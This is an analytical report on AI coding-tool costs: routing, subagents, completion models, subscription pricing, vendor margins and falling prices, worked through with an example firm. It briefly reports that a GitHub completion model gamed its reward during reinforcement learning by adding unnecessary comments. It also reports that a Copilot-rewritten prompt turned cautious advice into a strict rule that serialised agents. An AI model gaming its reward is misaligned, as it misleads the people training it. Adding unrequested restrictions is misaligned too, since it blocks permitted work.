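A router chooses the model before the work starts, which avoids paying for two attempts. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, calculate the saving from the price gap and the share of requests that go to the large model. If the large model costs 25 times as much and gets only the hard requests, which make up 2% of the total, the bill is lower by a factor of 16.9 than if the large model handled everything. If those hard requests also need 100 times as many tokens as the others, the factor is only 1.46.

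The same effect limits the savings at the 200-developer firm. With Databricks' mix of tasks, 10,000 of the firm's 40,000 monthly tasks would be easy. Moving them from Claude Opus 5.5 to Haiku 5.5 would save $5,315 a month, or 24% of the bill, if all tasks used the same number of tokens. If easy tasks used half the average, the saving would be 12%. If Haiku failed 10% of the easy tasks and Opus 3%, Haiku would produce 700 more failures a month. An extra five-minute review for each of those failures would cost $5,250, nearly all of the $5,315 saving.

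A router also has to identify which tasks the small model can do, and the model's average success rate isn't enough for that. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that is right 90% of the time, a large one that is right 99% of the time, and a target of 98%. If the router can't distinguish easy requests from hard ones, it has to send 89% of all requests to the large model, and the bill falls by only about a tenth.

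Difficulty labels alone add little to a cascade's savings. In the GLM experiment, a router used human estimates of how long each fix would take to send hard problems straight to the large model. It saved 17.9%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the plain cascade. The labels don't show which easy and medium problems the small model will fail, and a router that could predict those failures would save considerably more.

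Routers can fail badly on unfamiliar work. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Router*, trained several simple routers on about 7,000 short coding tasks and then tested them on 176 longer agent tasks. The models the routers chose solved 9% to 21%, compared with 31% for choosing models at random and 57% for always using Claude Opus 4.6. A more elaborate router, which used records of how each model had done on similar tasks, reached 62.5%. But GPT-5.4, one of the models it could choose from, later solved 75% on its own, so finding the best single model would have helped more than routing did.

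A router may do better if it sees some of the cheap model's work before choosing a model. In SWE-Router, the cheap model works for a few turns, then a 7-billion-parameter model reads the record and predicts whether the cheap model will succeed. If success looks unlikely, the large model starts again from the original request, because seeing the cheap model's reasoning can lead it into the same mistakes. Son and colleagues score routers on a scale where 1 means the large model's results at the cheap model's price. With DeepSeek as the cheap model, the router scored 0.78 after two turns and 0.63 when it read only the task description. These figures are rough because the test used only 100 new problems.

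### Routing at Databricks and AT&T

Databricks sells a router and also uses it for its own engineers. *Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway*, by Mathur, Zhou and colleagues, describes how a small, fast model labels each task by the part of the system it affects, the evidence in the request and how localised the fix looks. The router starts from a medium-priced model and uses these labels to move to a cheaper or more expensive one. On Databricks' own benchmark, it cost 35% less per task than using Claude Opus 5 for everything and got better results than any single model. On public benchmarks, it cost 56% less and matched Opus 5's results.

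Opus 5 is now an expensive baseline. The example firm's task costs 41% less on Opus 5.5, so switching to it, which means changing one setting, would save about as much as the router did on Databricks' own benchmark. The firm could also route between Opus 5.5 and cheaper models, but it shouldn't expect a further saving of the same percentage.

Real sessions are also messier than benchmark tasks. Mathur and colleagues point out that a developer's first message is often vague, and that the router commits to a model after reading it. The developer may then use the same session for a different, harder task. Databricks is therefore starting with work that software specifies in full, such as code reviews and scheduled jobs.

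AT&T's result is less precise. Mark Austin of AT&T told The Information, in an interview quoted by Gergely, that the cost of some advanced AI tasks, such as coding, fell by "as much as 56%" after the company adopted LiteLLM's routing software, while quality fell by 2%. The 56% is a maximum for some tasks, although Gergely summarises it as a cut in AT&T's whole AI bill. AT&T doesn't sell the router, but LiteLLM, which does, repeats the figure in its *august townhall updates*. AT&T (2026) also claims savings of up to 90% but doesn't give the calculation.

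A 2% loss of quality can be worth accepting. If the example firm cut its $22,000 bill by 56% but had two more failures per hundred tasks, it would save $12,320 and have 800 more failures. It would still save money overall if each extra failure cost less than $15.40, or about ten minutes of a developer's time. However, some of AT&T's saving comes from using open models, which aren't necessarily small. Austin told Fierce Network that the company expects to send 25% to 40% of its tokens to open models this year (*Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy*).

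Routers need current test results, so someone has to test new models as they come out. Mathur and colleagues count 33 new models in 2026. If an engineer at $100 an hour spent half a day testing each, the labour would cost $13,200 a year, excluding the cost of tokens. That is about a seventh of what a 35% saving would be worth to the example firm. The testing often leads to no change. *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale*, by Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues, also from Databricks, reports that the payments company Stripe tested Opus 4.7, found it no better than Opus 4.6 but more expensive, and didn't offer it to its developers.

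### Losing the cache when switching models

Switching models mid-task discards the cache. As Kumar explains in *TurnCost* (2026), moving a single call to a cheaper model therefore saves money on input only if new input to that model costs less than cached input to the stronger one.

Among the rented models priced earlier, only Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna pass that test, because their new input costs less than cached input on Opus 5.5. A small model on the firm's own busy server could also pass, since processing 50,000 tokens on an H100 costs about half a cent, compared with one cent to reread them on Opus 5.5.

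A longer switch can still save money. If the example firm moves a task from Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5, processing the old context costs an extra 9 cents, but each call then costs 1.4 cents less. The switch therefore saves money if at least seven of the task's 20 calls remain. Returning to Opus later adds to the cost, especially if its cache has expired.

For this reason, Databricks normally keeps one model for a whole session. LiteLLM, however, reports that routing with caching cost about 50% less than caching alone in its own tests, because its router usually returned to each model before that model's cache expired. The model still has to process whatever the other models added in the meantime. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of routing for tool use, choosing a model once at the start cost 19.2% less than choosing again at every turn, but accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points. Whether to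 switch therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be, as well as on caching costs.

### Large models that plan and cheaper models that carry out

A large model can delegate parts of a job to a cheaper model, called a subagent. The subagent does each part in a fresh context and returns only a short result, so the large model keeps its own cache.

The cascade condition applies to each part of a task that is delegated. Suppose the firm hands 12 of a task's 20 calls to a subagent. Those calls would cost 33 cents on Opus 5.5 and 1.1 cents on Haiku 5.5. Delegating also requires two extra Opus calls, to write the instructions and check the result, which cost 5.5 cents. Delegation saves money if Haiku succeeds more than 20% of the time. With Sonnet 5.5 as the subagent, the 12 calls cost 16.5 cents and the threshold rises to 67%.

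Very small pieces of work aren't worth delegating to a cheap model. Kumar used records of 600 coding-agent runs to calculate the effect of having a cheap model summarise each tool's output before the main model reads it. Summarising saved no more than cutting the output short. When only the largest outputs went to the cheap model, the total cost rose in half the settings. The typical output was already under 300 tokens.

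Products that combine models differ in which one runs the task. In Anthropic's Advisor Tool, the cheaper model runs it and calls a stronger one for help, whereas in Cognition's Devin Fusion, the expensive model runs it and delegates parts of it. Wendell and colleagues describe both but don't compare their costs. The Advisor Tool depends on the cheaper model detecting when it needs help, which weak models often do badly.

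Uber uses cheaper models for subagents by default and lets engineers override the choice. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, calculates the company's spending by multiplying six quantities. Uber wants two of them to grow: the number of users and how many sessions each user starts. It tries to reduce the other four, which are the number of turns in a session, the model requests each turn needs, the tokens in each request and the price of a token. With one model held fixed, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by 34% from its peak and the cost per session by 52%. Neither fall can come from switching to smaller or open models. Uber attributes the savings to changes in how it used the model:

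- Agents compress their context at 400,000 tokens, even if the model accepts a million.
- Reasoning effort is medium by default.
- Interactive sessions keep their cache for an hour instead of five minutes.
- Agents look up tools when they need them. Loading all the descriptions at the start had added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to every request.
- Agents write scripts that call several tools at once, which cut token use by more than half even on small database queries.
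- A searchable map of Uber's code and data helps agents find information in fewer steps.

Weekly requests also grew 9.4-fold between February and August, while total spending has been roughly stable since April. These periods differ, so Uber didn't necessarily get 9.4 times as many requests for the same money. A 34% lower cost per request offsets only a 1.5-fold increase in requests. If requests grew by more than that after April, cheaper models and changes in the mix of work must account for the rest. Medisetty calls the subagent setting the more effective of Uber's two default model choices but doesn't give its savings separately. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* reports that Uber also uses a router, though Medisetty lists dynamic routing as still in progress.

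### Small models as judges

A small model can also improve another small model's work by choosing among several attempts. Crupi and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters to judge whether code is correct, using about 19,500 Java functions that tests had marked as right or wrong. A small generator then wrote up to ten versions of each new function, and a judge model picked the one it rated most likely to be correct without running any of them.

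| Generator family | Small model alone | Ten attempts and a 3B judge | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B and 32B | 36.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder, 1.3B and 33B | 32.6% | 44.7% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | 41.9% | 47.2% | 54.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and its judge beat a model ten times as large. Picking one of Qwen's ten attempts at random gave only 37.7%, so the judge accounted for nearly all of the gain. Gemma gained less, partly because its ten attempts were often alike. The judges were far from reliable, however, and the best one scored only 0.57 for agreement with the test results, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge can therefore help choose among attempts, but it is a poor substitute for tests when a cascade must decide whether to accept one.

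Crupi and colleagues price a card that runs both small models at about $1,000 and one that runs the 32-billion-parameter model at $17,500. This overstates the gap, because a 4-bit version of the larger model needs only 16 GB for its weights and could also fit on the cheaper card. Ten attempts with Qwen took 19.7 seconds on the cheaper card, while one attempt with the large model took 6.7 seconds on the expensive card. GPT-4.1 mini solved 61.9% of the problems in a single attempt, more than any team of small models. The study covers only single functions, and ten attempts at a long agent task would cost much more.

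### Small models that draft for large ones

Speculative decoding uses a small model to speed up a large one without changing the quality of its output. The small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own, then the small model drafts again. As Rajput and colleagues explain, the acceptance rule guarantees that the output follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

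The method saves time because the large model fetches its weights only once to check several tokens. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft has k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is:

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With an 80% acceptance rate and four drafted tokens, each pass of the large model yields an average of 3.4 tokens. If drafting each token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, generation is about 2.8 times as fast as with the large model alone. The gain shrinks on a busy server, where checking rejected tokens uses arithmetic capacity that other users need.

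The operator of the large model has to install the draft model, because the two must exchange token probabilities at every step. A firm that hosts an open model can do this itself, but a customer of a closed model can't, and benefits only if the laboratory does it and offers faster replies or lower prices as a result.

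## What the choice means for the design and pricing of coding products

A coding assistant has to show a completion before the programmer types the next few characters, but it can take ten minutes to fix a bug because the programmer can do other work in the meantime. GitHub and Cursor therefore use specialised models for suggestions in the editor and offer general frontier models for larger requests. Suggestions and larger requests also differ so much in cost that one flat fee can rarely cover both.

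### Completion in under half a second

JetBrains, which makes code editors, designed its code completion model to answer 90% of requests within 500 milliseconds on a GPU with 80 GB of memory (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, *Mellum*, 2025). To meet that target, it chose a model with 4 billion parameters and a context of about 8,000 tokens. A request typically takes 400 milliseconds, or 700 at the busiest times of day.

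The serving formulas show why a much larger model would struggle. Suppose an H100 reads an 8,000-token prompt at 40% of its peak arithmetic speed, then writes 80 tokens (about eight lines) as fast as its memory allows:

| | 4 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 0.16 seconds | 1.28 seconds |
| Writing the suggestion | 0.19 seconds | 1.55 seconds |
| Total | 0.35 seconds | 2.83 seconds |

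An operator can shorten the wait by caching most of the prompt or splitting the large model across several chips, but the extra chips add to the cost of every request.

Completion also generates many requests, four million a month if each of the example firm's 200 developers triggers 1,000 a day. With 2,000 input tokens and 20 output tokens each, they would cost about $33,600 on Claude Opus 5.5, more than all the firm's agent tasks, and about $840 on Haiku 5.5. A model the size of Mellum could handle the load, about seven requests a second, on a single H100 at $1,460 a month. The firm's agents need eight such chips because their contexts are much longer.

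Besides being small and fast, a completion model needs training to "fill in the middle", which means writing code that fits between the text before and after the cursor. General chat models often repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*.

A completion model must also stop at the right point. JetBrains' own test measures the share of suggested lines that match the real code before the first mismatch. Mellum scored 0.69, while Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.29 with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.19 with 7 billion. Pavlichenko and colleagues suspect that larger models write past the end of the current block and spoil a suggestion that started well. The test favours Mellum because it supplies project context in the same way as Mellum's training did. On SAFIM, a public test, Mellum solved 52% of the problems and the 8-billion-parameter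 Seed-Coder solved 61%.

GitHub reports that its latest completion model for Copilot has 35% lower latency than the previous one and three times its throughput, but the company doesn't publish the model's size or its latency in milliseconds. GitHub trained the model on code from nearly 10 million repositories, then used reinforcement learning to reward useful suggestions. An early version increased its reward by adding unnecessary comments, so GitHub had to penalise those comments.

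Copilot also has a feature that runs many times a minute to predict the programmer's next edit, which may be on another line. GitHub first tried existing models and found that the small ones were fast but predicted poorly, while the large ones were accurate but too slow. Its first custom model was trained on pull requests (finished changes that developers submit for review) and did worse than an ordinary model. It tended not to edit unfinished code, which is what a programmer has on the screen. GitHub got better results by training on recordings of volunteers editing code.

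### Two designs for the same assistant

Suppose the example firm can choose between two assistants. One runs a 4-billion-parameter completion model and a 32-billion-parameter agent model on servers the firm rents. The other is sold by subscription, like GitHub Copilot, and uses Opus 5.5 for agent tasks.

| | Small models on the firm's servers | Rented frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Fast unless the server is overloaded | Fast, using the seller's specialised model |
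| Small edits and explanations | Usually good enough | Good |
| Open-ended work across many files | Fails often | Much more reliable |
| Without an internet connection | Works only if the servers are on the firm's network | Doesn't work |
| Where the code goes | To machines the firm controls | To the seller and the laboratory |
| If a supplier changes its terms | The firm keeps the models it has downloaded | The firm accepts the change or moves |
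| Staff | Engineers to run servers, test models and maintain the tools | Someone to manage budgets and settings |

A product built on a small model works best when its designers limit the tasks the model is given. Mellum is trained to stay within one function or loop, and the editor cuts off anything beyond that. Similarly, a button that writes a test for the selected function can send the model the right context and specify a fixed output format. With an empty chat box, users are likely to make requests the model can't handle, and they won't know in advance which ones those are.

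Running completion on a developer's laptop is harder than running it on a server. JetBrains publishes compressed versions of Mellum for people who can't send code off their machines, but most developers have no suitable graphics card, and on an ordinary processor a suggestion can take up to three seconds. JetBrains also ships local models with roughly 100 million parameters, 40 times fewer than Mellum. In Python, programmers using these models write 25% of their code with completion, compared with 39% for the cloud model. The gap is smaller in Java, where the shares are 42% and 49%. These figures come from different groups of users, so the gaps may partly reflect who chooses each product.

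A firm that needs privacy but not offline use can avoid most of this loss by putting the 4-billion-parameter model on its own server. The firm should probably use one model for all its programming languages. Pavlichenko and colleagues found that a version of Mellum trained further on Python alone was no better at Python than the multilingual one, and each additional model adds to the server bill. JetBrains has since released a larger model that also suits private servers. *Introducing Mellum2* (2026) describes it as having 12 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, and suggests using it for subagents and routing as well as coding features.

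For the cost comparison, the firm's own set-up consists of one H100 for completion ($1,460 a month), eight for agents ($11,680) and $10,000 of an engineer's time. The subscription includes completions, and the firm pays Opus 5.5's token prices for agent tasks:

| Agent tasks per month | Own servers | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $23,140 | $11,000 |
| 40,000 | $23,140 | $22,000 |
| 80,000 | $34,820 | $44,000 |

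The cost of the firm's own servers is predictable until they are full, then jumps. At 80,000 tasks, the firm needs a second agent server if all the work must happen in office hours. The subscription bill rises steadily and can double without anyone deciding to spend more. But the table compares the cost of attempts, whether or not they succeed, and the 32-billion-parameter model would fail more often. At 40,000 tasks a month, if it failed ten more in every hundred, five minutes of review for each extra failure would cost $30,000 a month, more than the servers.

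### Why flat subscriptions broke

Coding assistants were first sold as flat subscriptions, which still makes sense for completion. At Haiku 5.5 prices, a developer who triggers 1,000 completions a day costs the seller about $4.20 a month. The same developer's 200 agent tasks cost $110 at Opus 5.5 prices. A $19 fee easily covers the completions but not the agent tasks.

According to Tech Times' *Cursor's 18-Month Data Shows Vibe Coding's Real State* (2026), the top 1% of Cursor's users produce 46 times as much code as the median user. If costs followed the same pattern, with 99 users costing $10 each and one costing $460, that one user would account for almost a third of the seller's costs. Raising everyone's fee is a poor solution because light users then leave, which raises the average cost of those who remain.

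GitHub ended flat pricing for agents on 1 June 2026. The company said in its announcement that a quick question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost the customer the same, and that it had been absorbing much of the difference. The monthly fees haven't changed, but each now buys an equal amount of credit, which Copilot uses up at each model's token prices. A Business seat costs $19 and includes $19 of credit. Firms can pool the credit and set budgets for teams or individuals. Completions and next-edit suggestions remain free on every plan.

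With 200 seats, the example firm would have $3,800 of credit a month. At Opus 5.5 prices, its agents would use that up in about three and a half working days, and the firm would owe another $18,200 for the rest of the month. At Haiku 5.5 prices, the whole month's work would cost $740, which the credit would cover. GitHub no longer lets customers who run out of credit continue on a cheaper model at no extra charge, so they have to choose the cheaper model before the credit is gone.

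Laboratories can afford generous flat plans for longer than companies that resell their models. In *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), Willison estimates using about $1,000 of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, on $100 plans. If serving those tokens costs a laboratory a tenth of the list price, it breaks even, while a reseller without a discount would lose $900 a month on each plan. The Decoder reports that a $200 Claude Code subscription may use up to $5,000 of computing a month, so even a laboratory could lose money on the heaviest users. Willison says larger companies can no longer buy such plans.

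Sellers still offer flat fees when use is light or the buyer has enough bargaining power. The Information reports that the food company Mars chose Google's Gemini as its chatbot because Google agreed to a fixed fee per seat for most of about 62,000 Mars employees. Few of these employees are likely to run coding agents all day.

### Margins and dependence on suppliers

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of the service:

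gross margin = (revenue − direct costs) ÷ revenue

The Information reported that Cursor's gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, so the company spent $1.23 for every dollar of revenue before paying for research or most of its staff. The margin became positive only around the spring. Margins at other companies may look better than they are, because some AI start-ups record part of their model costs as marketing.

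Newcomer, a technology newsletter, reported that the worst losses came from a minority of individual subscribers who used the product very heavily, and that much of the money went to Anthropic. Business contracts, which combined a fee per seat with charges for use, had far better margins. This fits the pattern expected from flat fees. These reports rely on unnamed sources or leaked figures, so the percentages are less certain than figures from published accounts would be.

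A specialised model can improve such a margin. The research firm Sacra attributes Cursor's small profit in April 2026 to the company's own Composer model and its greater use of cheaper models. Composer is not a small model, and Cursor saved mainly because it no longer paid another laboratory's price for every token.

The other reason to own a model is that the supplier may compete for the same customers. Cursor depended mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the rival coding agents Codex and Claude Code. A competing supplier can raise its prices, undercut the reseller or withdraw its models, as OpenAI planned to do after SpaceX bought Cursor. IDC (2026) argues that a strong model of its own would also let Cursor release improvements without waiting for its competitors.

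Owning a coding model takes a lot of staff. Cursor had about 20 researchers working on Composer, according to The Decoder. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for next-edit suggestions, and over one summer it tested nearly 30 without finding one good enough to replace the current model. Mellum's main training run took 256 H100s about 14 days, which would cost roughly $172,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. If the Mellum paper's 13 authors each worked on it for a year at $200,000, their pay would be $2.6 million, about 15 times the cost of that run. JetBrains can spread the cost over hundreds of thousands of users. A firm with 200 developers can't spread the cost this way, but it can download Mellum for free.

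### Renewal shocks and spending limits

Charging by usage moves the seller's losses onto the heaviest customers. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes an IT consultancy that had paid Cursor about $200,000 a year for 800 licences. At renewal, Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same use, and the consultancy negotiated this down to $250,000. The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva faced roughly fivefold increases, and Sanofi's chief digital officer said that Claude Code offered a better deal.

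Moving to Claude Code hasn't necessarily made these customers' bills smaller. The same consultancy expects to pay Anthropic at least $10 million this year, up from almost nothing in 2025. It may be getting far more work done, but it has also moved its spending to a supplier that rarely negotiates. Gergely interviewed people at 15 businesses and found that some companies spent more than $5 million a year with Anthropic and got no discount, while Cursor offered discounts to some customers that spent over $1 million.

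Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, then introduced a limit of $1,500 per employee per month for each coding agent. Spending on Cursor doesn't reduce the allowance for Claude Code. Willison calculates that an engineer who used two tools to the limit would spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay of an Uber software engineer in the United States.

This limit is generous. The example firm's developers each use $110 of Opus 5.5 a month, and $1,500 would buy each of them about 2,700 standard tasks. The limit restrains extreme use but does little to push ordinary users towards small models. A much lower allowance would push them that way. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) describes a leaked memo from the consultancy Accenture under which central funds pay $29 per person a month for Claude and project budgets pay for the rest. The $29 would buy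 53 standard tasks on Opus 5.5 or almost 1,600 on Haiku 5.5. Accenture denies having set a firm limit and says the figure illustrated one part of its funding.

Low spending limits can be hard to keep. At a financial company that Gergely interviewed, developers used up a planned monthly limit of $100 in three to five working days. Other firms ration models by role. The Information reports that the security company Zscaler gives software engineers more powerful models than it gives its legal and marketing staff.

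The clearest reason to set limits is to protect against mistakes. One of Gergely's interviewees had a colleague who spent about $10,000 in a week because of a caching error. In Axios' *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls*, Databricks co-founder Patrick Wendell describes customers that accidentally spent tens of millions of dollars in a month. Databricks sells software to prevent this, so it has a reason to publicise such cases. A firm running its own server faces less risk, because a runaway agent can use up the machine's capacity and slow everyone down but can't increase the rent.

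### How GitHub cut the cost of its agent

A seller can also reduce the bill by changing what it sends to the model. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes an unsuccessful attempt with RTK, a program that shortens command output before the agent reads it. Agents completed about as many tasks as before, but the average task used more tokens and took longer because the agent had to take extra turns to recover text it needed.

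GitHub then wrote its own compressor, and the first versions had the same fault. They shortened the output of "git diff", which lists changes to code, and agents went back for the missing lines. The final version leaves source code and the output of unfamiliar commands unchanged. It groups search results without dropping any, and shortens repetitive messages from installing, building and testing software only when it can make them substantially shorter. The agent can still retrieve the full text, and GitHub tracks how often it does so as a sign that the compressor has removed something useful.

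GitHub tested four successful changes on real users in separate experiments:

| Change | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Compressing repetitive command output | 5.5% |
| Removing line numbers from files the agent reads | 3.1% |
| Shortening the instructions for launching subagents | 2.9% |
| Delivering the results of background work without extra model calls | 2.3% |

The line numbers were left over from an older editing tool that needed them, so removing them lost nothing. Shortening the instructions was riskier. GitHub had Copilot rewrite its own prompt to about half the length, and the new version turned cautious advice about parallel work into a strict rule, so independent agents ran one after another. GitHub didn't find the problem in offline tests, only in an experiment with users. It replaced the rule with one sentence: "Independent agents can run in parallel; consider side effects."

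If the four savings were independent, they would total about 13%, or $2,900 a month for the example firm, but GitHub warns that the effects may not simply add up. It also found that tighter tool instructions, which it tried after good results in code review, raised the cost of its command-line agent, so each product needs its own tests. A company with millions of users can run tests that detect a 2% difference, but the example firm would struggle to do so. If it builds an assistant around its own small model, it would have to rely on improvements that others publish.

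### The best customers for each design

The best reason to build a product on small models is that the seller can offer unlimited use. Copilot charges for chat and agents by the token but includes unlimited completions in a $10 plan. A feature that costs almost nothing per use can run continuously, even when the programmer hasn't asked for anything. This suits editor makers with many users, and developers who mostly want help with code they are writing themselves. A bank or defence contractor that can't send its code outside the organisation may also accept weaker agents in return for control, since it can't use the frontier product.

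Most other firms benefit from a frontier model because developers can ask it for almost anything, and it costs little compared with their pay. An agent that costs $110 a month pays for itself if it saves a $90-an-hour developer about 73 minutes a month. An e-commerce company with about 2,000 developers told Gergely that it allows nothing weaker than Opus 4.7 for coding, because a small mistake in its live systems could waste hours of work. Companies like this, with expensive engineers and varied work, have little reason to choose a small model for their main agent.

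About half of Gergely's interviewees were letting spending rise while they tried to measure the benefits. One start-up with 50 employees considered running Kimi or Qwen on its own hardware to control long-term costs better, but leaned towards a bigger budget because the hardware was a large investment and it didn't want to lose momentum. A games studio with about 5,000 employees hadn't introduced Claude Code because $200 per developer a month seemed too much. That pays for about two and a quarter hours of work at $90 an hour, but the studio would have to find the money in this year's budget, before anyone had measured the hours saved. A cheap subscription with unlimited completions and a small allowance for agents may be the most it can approve.

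## How falling prices and rising use change the comparison over several years

A firm that buys a server in December 2026 will probably want to use it until the end of 2029. During that time, a firm using a paid service could switch to a better or cheaper model many times. Moving from Claude Opus 5 to its successor, Opus 5.5, cut the price of the example firm's standard agent task by 41%. A comparison at today's prices may be out of date within months.

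### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. As Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the estimate uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each one, the researchers calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which gives:

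yearly factor = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.47)^4 ≈ 13

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less.

The cost of a given ability falls more slowly as the ability ages. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that laboratories can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. Prices should therefore fall more slowly for short functions and small edits, which models have handled for years, than for long agent tasks.

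None of the five benchmarks tests coding, and the rate of decline varies a lot even within mathematics. According to figures from Erol and colleagues cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another. Prices may also have fallen faster than AI companies' costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr points out that these companies are making large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the price drop.

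OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 show how quickly a cost comparison can become outdated. GPT-6 Astra appeared in early September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Within three weeks, a cheaper model scored one point lower than Astra on a general intelligence index and cost $0.72 per task, compared with Astra's $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. The example firm's standard task costs $1.85 at GPT-6 Astra's prices and $0.275 at GPT-6.2 Sol's, which is the same saving.

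The result for coding is less impressive. GPT-6.1 Sol scored two points below GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower still, mainly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions about a codebase. A firm that moved its coding from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol would have saved most of what it was spending on the model but got a somewhat weaker agent.

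### A slower estimate

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a different method and finds a much slower fall. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a scale of ability based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The list price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the savings therefore came from switching to newer models.

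Epoch AI looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score, which may be a model that needs fewer tokens. Zhu measures how token prices relate to ability across the whole market, using list prices without discounts for cached input. Those discounts greatly affect what agents cost to run. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, the price of output and uncached input fell by 20%, but the price of cached input fell by 60%, so the cost of the example firm's task fell by 41%, from $1.85 to $1.10.

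The decline in Zhu's index was also uneven. Half of it came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models arrived, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which is what a firm needs to know, but could not tell from the data whether that price had risen or fallen.

The price firms paid per token fell faster in 2026 than Zhu's index did. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from the payments company Ramp showing that this effective price fell by 41% between March and early September, or about 65% a year if the fall continued at that rate. This could reflect cheaper cached input and customers moving to cheaper models, as well as price cuts.

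### A server bought for three years

With estimates this far apart, a firm should test a purchase against several rates. Suppose the example firm buys the eight-H200 server priced earlier at $370,000. Electricity and an engineer's time cost another $11,100 a month. The firm would otherwise pay $22,000 a month for its 40,000 tasks on Opus 5.5 or whatever replaces it at the same quality. If the service price falls by a fraction d each year, the saving in month m is:

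saving = $22,000 × (1 − d)^((m − 1) ÷ 12) − $11,100

Once the saving becomes negative, the firm would do better to switch the server off, even though it has already paid for it. The last column shows how much of the purchase price the firm would then have to recover by selling the server to break even over the whole period:

| Yearly fall in service price | Month when the server stops paying | Total saved by then, or in three years | Resale value needed |
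|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not within three years | $392,400 | None |
| 7% | Not within three years | $314,300 | 15% |
| 40% | Month 18 | $83,200 | 78% |
| 65% | Month 9 | $43,400 | 88% |
| 92% (13-fold) | Month 5 | $21,300 | 94% |

If prices stay constant, the server pays for itself in month 34, just before the three years are up. If prices fall by 40% a year, Zhu's figure, it recovers less than a quarter of its price before the service becomes cheaper than running the server. The calculation favours the server because it leaves out interest and assumes that the server's model does the work as well as Opus.

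The prices in the resale column are more achievable than they look, because GPU rents rose in 2026. A firm might sell an 18-month-old server for 78% of its purchase price during a shortage. But its success would then depend on chips staying scarce, and it could lose heavily if the shortage ended.

Rising use helps the owner. If the firm's use grows by two-thirds a year while the price falls by 40%, the bill it avoids stays at $22,000. The H200s have enough memory for about 80 tasks at once, nearly twice what the firm needs now, so the server can handle this growth for about 15 months. After that, the firm has to pay for the extra tasks elsewhere, and its saving on the tasks the server still handles starts to shrink as the price keeps falling.

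Tuned models lose value in the same way. In the earlier example, tuning and testing a model for one codebase added about 9 cents to each task, while a 40% price cut would take 22 cents off the same task on Opus 5.5. Tuning therefore makes sense only if a firm expects to recover the cost within months or has another reason to do it, such as keeping its code private.

### How far small models lag behind the frontier

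The same progress improves small models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less on several measures of general ability. The lag is longer for very small models. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, the SmolLM2 models, which have at most 1.7 billion parameters each, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier.

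Small models also seem to lag frontier models by less than a year on bug fixes. Qwen 3.6 27B, released in spring 2026, scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the 74.9% listed for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Different harnesses and memorised solutions make this comparison rough. The lag is probably greater on longer work, where small models still score far below frontier models.

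The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones may not keep shrinking. It closed briefly in 2024 but reopened in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

A firm that owns a server benefits when small models improve. When Qwen 3.8 27B replaced Qwen 3.6 27B, the firm could download it and get a much better agent from the same machine. In that sense, the server stays useful longer than a tuned model, which the firm would have to train again.

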